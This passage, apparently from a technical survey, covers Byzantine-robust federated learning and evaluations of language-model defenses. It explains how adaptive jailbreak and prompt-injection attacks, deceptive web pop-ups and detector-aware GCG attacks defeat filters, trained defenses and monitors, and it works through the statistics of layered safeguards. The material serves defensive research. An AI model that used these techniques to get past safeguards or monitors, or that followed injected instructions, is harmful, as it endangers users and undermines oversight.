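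In federated training, the share of dishonest participants can also change between rounds, because only some participants take part in each one. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are dishonest and the server picks 10 at random. The formula in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a chance of about 0.4% that at least six of the ten are dishonest. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 98%. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that when the dishonest are in the majority, a rule that uses only the current messages can't distinguish them from the honest participants.

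A single round in which dishonest workers hold a majority can undo a lot of training. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes a "shift-back" attack, in which dishonest workers wait for such a round and then send messages meant to return the model to its starting point. In tests with momentum, no robust rule withstood the attack until the researchers limited the size of each update.

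In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, the server instead saves every participant's latest momentum and combines all the saved values each round, including those of absent participants, so that a dishonest minority remains a minority. *SWB-DM* (2026) uses the same kind of store. In its threat model, the same participants are still dishonest for the entire run.

### Attacks on the repaired methods

Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack specifically for centered clipping. Older attacks start from the current honest mean, which may be far from the clipping center v, so the server clips them. The new attack starts from v, which is the previous round's result. Any participant who knows the step size can work out v from the last two models. The attack then adds a push at right angles to the model's direction of movement. Clipping depends only on the distance from v, so it never reduces the push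 below τ. Momentum even helps the attacker, because it steadies the model's direction and so keeps successive pushes aligned.

With 5 of 25 participants dishonest and β = 0.99, the setting Karimireddy and colleagues recommended, the attack cut accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100. This result undermines their experiments with 20% dishonest participants, which used attacks older than the defense. It does not refute their theorem, because the theorem covers centered clipping only up to 10% dishonest participants.

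Özfatura and colleagues propose a repair that sorts participants into random groups and moves the clipping center after each group, so that attackers can't predict the center. With momentum, the repair brought accuracy close to the level without attackers. They tested it against their new attack and four older ones, but none of the five was designed to defeat it.

Newer work still often uses old attacks. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) tests a method with two layers of momentum against the two attacks from 2019 and simple sign or label flips. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) goes somewhat further and lets the attacker see how the server's rule would respond to each message before choosing one. But the attacker has only four messages to choose from, so a stronger attack may exist.

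### Honest workers with different data

All the theorems about the repair so far assume that honest workers draw on the same data. Workers such as phones and hospitals draw on different data, and averaging over time can't remove a difference that is the same in every round.

A simplified version of an example in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) has two honest workers with the losses μx²/2 + εx and μx²/2 − εx. Their average loss is μx²/2, so the best shared model is x = 0. If a dishonest third worker copies the first, two of the three gradients are μx + ε. The median is therefore also μx + ε, and the model converges to x = −ε/μ. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 1, x is −10 and the honest workers' average loss is 5 instead of 0. Momentum doesn't help, because the third worker sends exactly what an honest worker with the first worker's data would send.

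*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves that no method in the broad class it studies can avoid such an error. The proof again uses two problems that have different minima but give the server the same information. The unavoidable error is of order δζ²/μ, where ζ² measures how much the honest workers' true gradients differ. This bound has the same form as the earlier one, with differences in data in place of noise. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* notes that momentum reduces the noise but not these differences.

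*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) describes an attack in which attackers find the direction in which honest gradients vary most and copy the worker furthest along it.

Özfatura and colleagues also tested participants with unequal shares of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their attack cut accuracy by 35% even under the trimmed mean with β = 0.99, which was more robust in this test than centered clipping. Centered clipping with τ = 0.1 and momentum failed to train the model even when every participant was honest. A small τ limits attackers' influence, but when participants' data differ, it also removes much of honest participants' contributions.

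## Language-model defenses tested on fixed lists of attacks

Most defenses for language models are supported only by test results, unlike the defenses for shared training, which came with theorems whose conditions did not always hold. How strongly those test results support a defense depends heavily on which attacks the testers tried.

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by planting instructions in material the model reads while working for them, such as an email, a web page or a database entry. If the model can use tools, it may follow those instructions and delete the user's files or send them to a stranger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) follows common usage in calling this "indirect" prompt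 injection, to distinguish it from "direct" prompt injection, in which the user types the unwanted instructions.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr and colleagues, designers usually test a defense either by running a published list of attack strings against it or by running a general-purpose attack program with little compute and without adapting it to the defense. A low success rate on a list is weak evidence, because the strings were listed for having worked against older models. Many designers also use known attacks to build the defense, and in the extreme case, a filter that memorized the list would block every string on it and nothing else.

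Automated attacks are also weaker on text than on images. An attack can adjust an image in tiny steps along a gradient, but it has to change text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a single change can alter the model's response unpredictably. GCG, a well-known gradient attack, makes 256,000 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people working by hand routinely do better. A language-model defense that survives an automated attack has therefore passed an easier test than an image classifier that survives a standard gradient attack.

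### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, which fall into four groups:

- Prompting defenses change the wording around the input. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that an optimizer found to discourage harmful answers.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on sample attacks so that it learns to resist them.
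- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate classifiers that block suspicious inputs or outputs.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if a tool call from the first run reappears.

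All four kinds of attacker propose an input, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. Gradient attacks estimate which wording changes should help. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks, while search uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. Human red-teamers rely on their own creativity.

For each defense, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They gave the reinforcement learning attacker the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense, and 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. The search attacker could make up to 800 queries per scenario. In the human contest, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and were not told whether a defense was in place.

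| Defense | Success of static or original attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | near 0% | above 80% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |

The figures for MELON and the four filters come from agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's, and it is about as high as it is without the defense. Reinforcement-learning attacks also succeeded on 98% of targets against RPO and on all targets against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. In the contest, people beat every challenge and found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON.

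Nasr and colleagues tested each defense the way its designers had, so they warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses. For example, MetaSecAlign's 96% and Circuit Breakers' 100% come from different tasks, models and attackers. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic graders are also models that an attack can fool.

All three training defenses used attacks prepared in advance, which had given image classifiers little protection either.

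### The same tests without a defense

Eight of the twelve defenses and several undefended models were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office and travel tasks while an attacker tampers with what it reads. The benchmark's standard attack never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Anyone testing a defense on that model with the standard attack would have measured an attack success rate of zero even if the defense did nothing.

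The adaptive results should also be compared with the undefended ones. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded in every scenario without a defense and in 95% to 99% with a prompting defense, so those defenses barely reduced its success rate. On GPT-5 Mini, some defenses worked better than the headline result suggests. Spotlighting lowered the rate from 75% to 47%, PIGuard to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, but the rate was still 75% with PromptGuard and was 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would raise the rate on GPT-5 Mini too. The search was run only once per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

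Filters also made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of them without a defense, 59% with Model Armor and 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI. PIGuard was the most robust of the four filters on Gemini, but an agent that completes so few tasks is not very useful, and a version tuned to raise fewer false alarms might also catch fewer attacks.

In 29 scenarios, both people and the search program attacked the same defended agent. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. However, these figures compare a crowd, often of several hundred people, with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the program did.

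### What knowing the defense adds

Most of these experiments give the attacker both a stronger attack and knowledge of the defense, but the results for MELON partly separate the two. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without being told how MELON works, because it happened to find inputs that triggered the harmful action only in the first of MELON's two runs. An attacker who knew the paper and the code succeeded 95% of the time. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, designers should plan for the 95% rate, but 76% is already high enough to make the defense ineffective.

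*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) makes this comparison for many defenses at once. It tests agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots. The attacker shows a pop-up that looks like an ordinary website notice, with a button that leads to a harmful address not visible in the screenshot. An attack counts as successful if the agent goes on to request a malicious download, type into a fake sign-in form or grant a permission.

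One attacker used the same pop-ups whatever the defense was. The other knew how the defense worked, though not its internal numbers, and had up to ten tries at each page. The researchers also ran an older set of pop-ups that openly stated the harmful task. These are the results for agents that see only the screen:

| Defense | Older, explicit pop-ups | New pop-ups, defense unknown | New pop-ups, defense known |
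|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | not applicable |
| WARD-2B (page classifier) | 0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (screenshot check) | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (action check) | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense (worked examples) | 0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

WARD-2B blocked every older download pop-up but almost none of the new ones, even though the attacker knew nothing about the defense, so a second fixed list was enough to refute the result from the first. Knowledge of the defense mattered a great deal for SnapGuard, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the page was. Visual complexity has little to do with harm, and an attacker can change it, as with the marks on the borders of the handwritten digits in 2017.

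Zhang, Zhong and colleagues report that the informed attacker had an average success rate of about 92% across ten defenses. The uninformed attacker averaged about 78% against the same defenses, so most of the failure did not depend on adaptation. The agent was a fairly small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a stronger one might have been harder to mislead with the same pop-ups.

Retraining WARD-2B on the new pages cut the attack's success rate to zero. But the retrained classifier also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for agents that see only the screen and 77% for agents that can also read the page's code. The zero success rate was measured on the fixed pages used in training, not against an attacker who adapted to the retrained classifier.

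### Detectors that read a model's internal signals

Some filters monitor the model's internal signals instead of the text, on the theory that a jailbreak leaves traces there. In June 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested four such detectors and their own, MTK, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. The attacker could see the whole system and added the detector's output to the loss that GCG tries to minimize. Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea to break detectors of adversarial images nine years earlier.

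| Detector | Ordinary GCG attacks caught | Tailored attacks caught, Llama 2 | Tailored attacks caught, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

To harm anyone, an attack has to jailbreak the model and escape detection. The paper multiplies the share of attacks that jailbreak the model by the share that the detector misses. On Vicuna the product is 0.88 × 0.15, or about 13%, for MTK, and averages 88% for the other four. The product equals the share of attacks that do both only if the two events are independent, but an attack that has to be disguised more heavily might also jailbreak the model less often.

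HiddenDetect and SaP failed because each monitors only certain layers of the network, so an attacker can carry out the attack in the others. MTK monitors every layer. At each one, it ranks a set of harmful and harmless reference prompts by how close they are to the input, and records how high the harmless ones rank. Jailbreaks tend to start near the harmful prompts and move toward the harmless ones in later layers.

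MTK's result is promising, but the people who designed MTK also designed the attack used to test it. Rankings have no useful gradient, so they gave the attacker a smooth substitute based on distances. The reliability of the result depends on how good that substitute is, as was true for thermometer encoding. The main comparison also runs each attack at the settings that jailbroke the model most often, but other settings might produce more undetected jailbreaks.

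### What developers report about their newest models

Developers of leading models now report adaptive tests in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives figures that OpenAI added in August. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI uses for automated red-teaming. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against Sol, and about 3% against two sister models.

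For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks found in earlier periods and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The retests use a fixed list of attacks, which is useful for checking whether old vulnerabilities have returned, but only the new rounds can provide evidence about attacks nobody had seen before.

Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive prompt injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model, down from 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

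These rates are far below the 47% to 81% that Nasr and colleagues measured on defended versions of GPT-5 Mini, but the two sets of figures may not be comparable. Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as lost if any of up to 800 queries succeeds, and a rate per attempt would be much lower for the same model. The developers also chose the attackers, so the results show how the models fare against the best attacks those companies could automate or buy. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence" of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, which is about as strong a claim as a test can support.

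### Attackers with limited attempts

Defenders of imperfect safeguards reply that real attackers lack a researcher's unlimited access. They pay for queries, they may not see a filter's score, and a company can close their accounts. OpenAI describes a cybersecurity system for its models that combines trained refusals and automatic classifiers with later review of usage and action against abusers. It has also trained Astra to refuse more when a user is flagged as possibly high risk. Unlike a static defense, such a system may therefore become harder to break with each failed attempt by a jailbreaker who has to practice on the company's servers.

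Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not consider the resources an attack requires, but their data include query counts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the scenarios where the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries was 13 without a defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. A determined attacker could easily send 46 queries, though an alert company might notice that many.

The human contest produced another encouraging result. In a scenario with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. However, the contest's success rates are noisy. In the PromptGuard scenario, attacks succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of six models. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the increase was probably due to differences in who took part or how much they had practiced.

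Bans and query limits are less effective against prompt injection, because attackers can practice on their own agent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took the pages that had worked against Qwen and showed them, without further tuning, to two other agents under the same defenses. The pages succeeded more than 80% of the time in each of the 42 combinations of agent and defense. The defenders of those two agents would have seen no failed attempts beforehand.

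Making attacks take more effort is a good reason to deploy a cheap filter, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But this doesn't justify trusting a near-zero success rate from a fixed list, because that rate doesn't measure the effort an attack requires. Even measured effort is only an upper limit, since a better attack may take fewer tries, and AI agents can now develop attack algorithms without human help. Cryptographers also rely on the difficulty of attacks, but they require that breaking a system take more computation than any existing technology can provide. Nasr and colleagues would not consider a defense secure in that sense if a day's work on rented processors could break it.

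### Limiting what hostile text can cause

All of these defenses try to make the model ignore hostile text or to catch it. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that some hostile text will get through and restricts what can happen next. It works against prompt injection in four steps:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but no outside material, and writes a plan as a short program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the program may use only a restricted part of the Python language.
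2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, a second, "quarantined" model reads the document and returns a value. This model can't use tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and permitted uses. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against security policies, which are also ordinary code.

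Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget to the address in Anna's latest email. The assistant plans to find the email, extract the address, fetch the budget and send it. An attacker who has tampered with the email can't add a step that deletes files, because the model that wrote the plan had no access to the email, but can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's own address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can change only the value of a variable. The interpreter's labels record that the address came from an email and that the budget is confidential, so a policy can forbid sending the budget to that address. A sandbox that only allows or forbids email as a whole would have let the message go.

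CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change which steps the plan contains or move data in a way the policies forbid. The guarantee covers every possible text, including text written by an attacker who has read the code, so it does not depend on a list of attacks that could go out of date. It assumes that the user's request is honest, that the interpreter has no exploitable bugs, and that the labels and policies are right. It does not cover jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. An injection can also falsify a summary or a price if the policies allow the result to be used.

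An agent that must settle its plan before reading anything is less flexible. It can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever is on the list my manager sent", because the steps are in the untrusted text. Accounts differ on how much this matters. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable performance on the tasks, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest". But Nasr and colleagues, who include five of CaMeL's designers, write that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

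The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDojo experiments because, in most of the scenarios they selected, the agent's plan does not depend on the untrusted text and the attack is certain to fail. A benchmark made up of such tasks tests CaMeL where it is most secure and most useful. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing it on tasks where the plan does depend on what the agent reads.

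*INFUSE* (2026) used CaMeL's central idea, a policy derived only from the user's request, to decide which shell commands an agent could run. In tests with five models, this barely changed the success rate of attacks. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, which left out most of CaMeL. Still, a shell command can do almost anything on a computer, so it may be hard to write a policy that permits the user's task and excludes the attacker's. The only added defense that measurably helped in *INFUSE* was Meta-SecAlign, the trained model that an adaptive attacker had beaten 96% of the time in 2025.

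## Red-team arithmetic that multiplies probabilities

Red-teamers, who test a system by attacking it, usually report success rates, such as an attack that works on 1% of tries or a filter that misses 1% of attacks. To estimate risks that nobody measured, such as the risk after 100 tries or behind two filters, the system's owner usually multiplies probabilities. If each try fails 99% of the time, 100 tries all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once 63% of the time. If each of two filters misses 1% of attacks, both miss 0.01%. These calculations are correct only if the tries, or the two filters' misses, are statistically independent.

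### Easy and hard requests

The 63% figure also assumes that all requests are equally hard. Suppose instead that a model answers a tenth of harmful requests 10% of the time and never answers the rest. The average success rate is still 1% per try. But after 100 tries at every request, the attacker almost certainly has answers to that tenth, so the average success rate rises only to 10%.

Repeated tries at any one request may well be independent here, but tries at a request picked at random are not, because a failure on the first try suggests that the request is a hard one. Uneven difficulty always makes the average success rate lower than the multiplied figure. Hard requests fail more often than an average one would, and easy requests can't make up for it because their success rate cannot exceed 100%.

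An attacker who will accept any harmful answer succeeds within 100 tries more than 99.99% of the time if he tries only the weak requests. A measured success rate of 1% per try is therefore compatible with a 10% risk from an attacker who needs a particular answer and near certainty from one who can choose.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured how success grows in practice. The attack makes random changes to a prompt and keeps trying until one version works. If A(N) is the share of prompts that it breaks within N tries, the results for many models roughly followed a power law:

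−log A(N) ≈ aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b depend on the model and on whether the attack uses text, images or sound. The fitted curve allowed the researchers to forecast success from a tenth as many tries.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* why this growth is much slower than multiplication predicts. They reanalyzed the data, which covered 159 harmful prompts and versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. For each individual prompt, the chance that every try fails shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as it should if the tries are independent. The power law appeared only in the average over prompts, because a few prompts had extremely low success rates. They prove that the exponent is b exactly when the density of prompts with a single-try success rate near p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ for small p.

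The simplest case is b = 1. Suppose the single-try rates are spread evenly between 0 and 2%, so that the average is again 1%:

| Tries | Prompts still unbroken, rates from 0 to 2% | Prompts still unbroken, all rates 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | practically none |

In the middle column, ten times as many tries eventually leaves a tenth as many unbroken prompts. The attack broke one version of Llama 3 faster than any power law. It succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of tries, so there was no tail of very hard prompts to slow the average. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, but it does not dispute the uneven prompt difficulty behind the curve.

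### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A developer with a few thousand test queries may go on to serve billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what the larger number will bring. For each test query i they estimate pᵢ, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. If the model answers n queries once each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

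1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This formula also multiplies probabilities, but it gives each query its own rate, so it still works when queries vary in difficulty. However, a small test probably misses the worst queries in a large deployment. Jones and colleagues estimate the rates for those queries by extrapolating from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. They found that −ln p tends to fall as a power of n, where p is the rate for the most dangerous of n queries.

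Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries produces a bad answer once in 163,000 attempts, so −ln p is 12, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 8,100, so −ln p is 9. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln p by ¾. For 100,000 queries, the forecast is 9 × ¾ × ¾, or about 5.1, which means a bad answer once in about 160 attempts, a far higher rate than that of any of the 1,000 test queries.

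When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts of the worst query were that close, and 34% were too low. But the researchers assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and they say their misuse forecasts concern attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who searches for dangerous queries will find them sooner than random sampling would.

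### Success per attempt and success per scenario

Some developers publish enough data to compare multiplied probabilities with measured success rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The prediction for ten attempts is close, but the prediction for 100 is far too high, since the model resisted every attempt in more than a third of the tests.

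Few developers report attack success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available in the spring of 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google and Meta showed no results by number of attempts.

In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of test scenarios in which at least one attempt does. In the coding and computer-use tests the attacker is a Gray Swan program, trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then run unchanged. The last column below is a calculation of how many scenarios would fall if all were equally hard and all attempts independent:

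| Test and model | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Scenarios predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 200 | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Computer use, Fable 5 | 2.50% | 200 | 6 of 14 | 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.18% | 200 | 1 of 14 | 4 |
| Browser use, Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 10 of 110 | 26 |

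Successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios. Five of 2,800 computer-use attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any of the 14 scenarios, the chance of all five falling in the same one would have been about one in 38,000. The attacker's success rate was 2.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen, so the average of 0.18% doesn't describe any of them.

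A per-attempt success rate also applies only to the attacker it was measured with. Gray Swan trained a second version of its program for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Fable 5.1 in the coding tests, this version succeeded on 56.87% of attempts, compared with 9.26% for the first version, and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 31. Nobody would have predicted these results by calculating how the first version would do with more attempts.

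### Learning from refusals

Treating each try as an independent draw also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a refusal. Suppose his first try has a 1% chance of success, and he learns enough from each refusal to raise his chance on the next try by one percentage point. His chance of succeeding within 20 tries is then 90%, compared with 18% for 20 independent tries at 1% each.

Uneven difficulty makes the multiplied figure too high for an average request, while learning makes it too low. A single-try rate doesn't show which effect is larger. The only way to find out is to let an attacker who learns use the full number of tries, as Nasr and colleagues did with their search program.

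The grader's mistakes also add up over long runs of tries. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks. If these mistakes are independent, after 100 tries per request it will report that 63% of requests broke the model, even if none did. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a real case in which researchers repeated the same requests many times without changing them. Measured success reached 100% with a grader that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter grader, and 42% in an informal check by hand. Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

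### Two layers and one hard attack

Developers often place several safeguards around a model, such as an input filter, the model's own training and an output filter. If each layer misses different attacks, the combination can be far stronger than any single layer. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped for the same benefit from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority output.

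Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed what separate work can and cannot achieve. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Pick two of these programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. For a given x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

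P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the multiplied figure. The second, the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is positive unless practically every input is equally hard. Even two programs written in complete isolation will therefore tend to fail together, because both are more likely to fail on the hard inputs.

The formula applies in the same way to two safeguards if θ(x) is the chance that a safeguard of that kind misses attack x. In each row here, the average miss rate is 1%:

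| Miss rate of each layer | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 1% on every attack | 0.01% |
| 10% on one attack in 10, none on the rest | 0.1% |
| 50% on one attack in 50, none on the rest | 0.5% |
| 100% on one attack in 100, none on the rest | 1% |

In the last row, the second layer adds nothing. The second row has the same mixture as the earlier example of weak and strong requests. Uneven difficulty hurt the attacker in that example, because he needed one success in many tries and his tries tended to fail together. In this table it hurts the defender, who needs only one of the two layers to catch an attack, because both layers tend to miss the same attacks.

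These figures are also averages over attacks that arrive by chance. In the second row, an attacker who sends only attacks of the weak kind gets 1% of them past both layers, which is 100 times the multiplied figure.

Layers of different kinds may do better. If θ_A and θ_B are their miss rates, the covariance of the two replaces the variance in the formula, and covariance can be negative. Suppose half of all attacks are in English. One layer misses 2% of the English attacks and none of the others, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer misses 1% of attacks overall, but no attack gets past both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) credits Littlewood and Miller with the theory that well-chosen differences of method can make joint misses rarer than independence would predict. Keeping the teams apart is not enough to achieve this, because someone has to choose methods with different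 weaknesses.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of independence. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

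Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 tests with more than one failure. The difference is about 100 standard deviations.

Many of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. More than one overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a line. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and programs from both universities shared them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others,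 and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones.

Their figures can also be used to calculate how much a second program helps. A program picked at random failed on about 702 tests in a million, and a random pair failed together on about 13. If the failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together on about 0.4. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 54, rather than the factor of about 1,900 expected from multiplying the probabilities. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applies to one small application and does not make N-version programming useless. It does mean that a system's reliability may be well below what the theory of independent failures predicts.

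AI-written programs show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes one experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

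Layers that use language models from different companies may still share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so for accurate models and for models that share a developer or a basic design. If accuracy makes errors more correlated, replacing two weak judges with two strong ones will lower each judge's miss rate, but the second judge may add less than expected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base model, so different brand names are weak evidence of independence.

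*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal knowledge and found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a majority vote reduces errors on easy questions, where it is least needed, but increases them on questions that most models get wrong. If each of three models has a 60% chance of error on such a question, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

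### Attackers who look for the overlap

So far the inputs have arrived by chance, but an attacker can search for one that every layer misses. *Adversarial Example Defenses* studied this with image classifiers. One of the combined defenses it tested, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's output for the original picture with its outputs for two simplified versions. One has fewer colors, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few. The two were meant to cover each other's weaknesses, and the combined detector was right 99.74% of the time against attackers who did not know about the defense.

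The researchers then attacked the simplifications one at a time. On handwritten digits, fooling an undefended classifier took an average change of size 1.38. Reducing the picture to two shades raised this to 3.86. With smoothing it was 1.29, so smoothing gave no protection. Combining the two gave little more protection than reducing the shades alone. The researchers also combined three detectors that were not designed to work together. Getting past all three took hardly more change than getting past the strongest one.

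For language models, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured a stack of seven safeguards. They start from an exact formula for two layers that see the same inputs. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two layers each miss 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises the rate at which both miss from 0.01% under independence to 0.11%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 0.31%.

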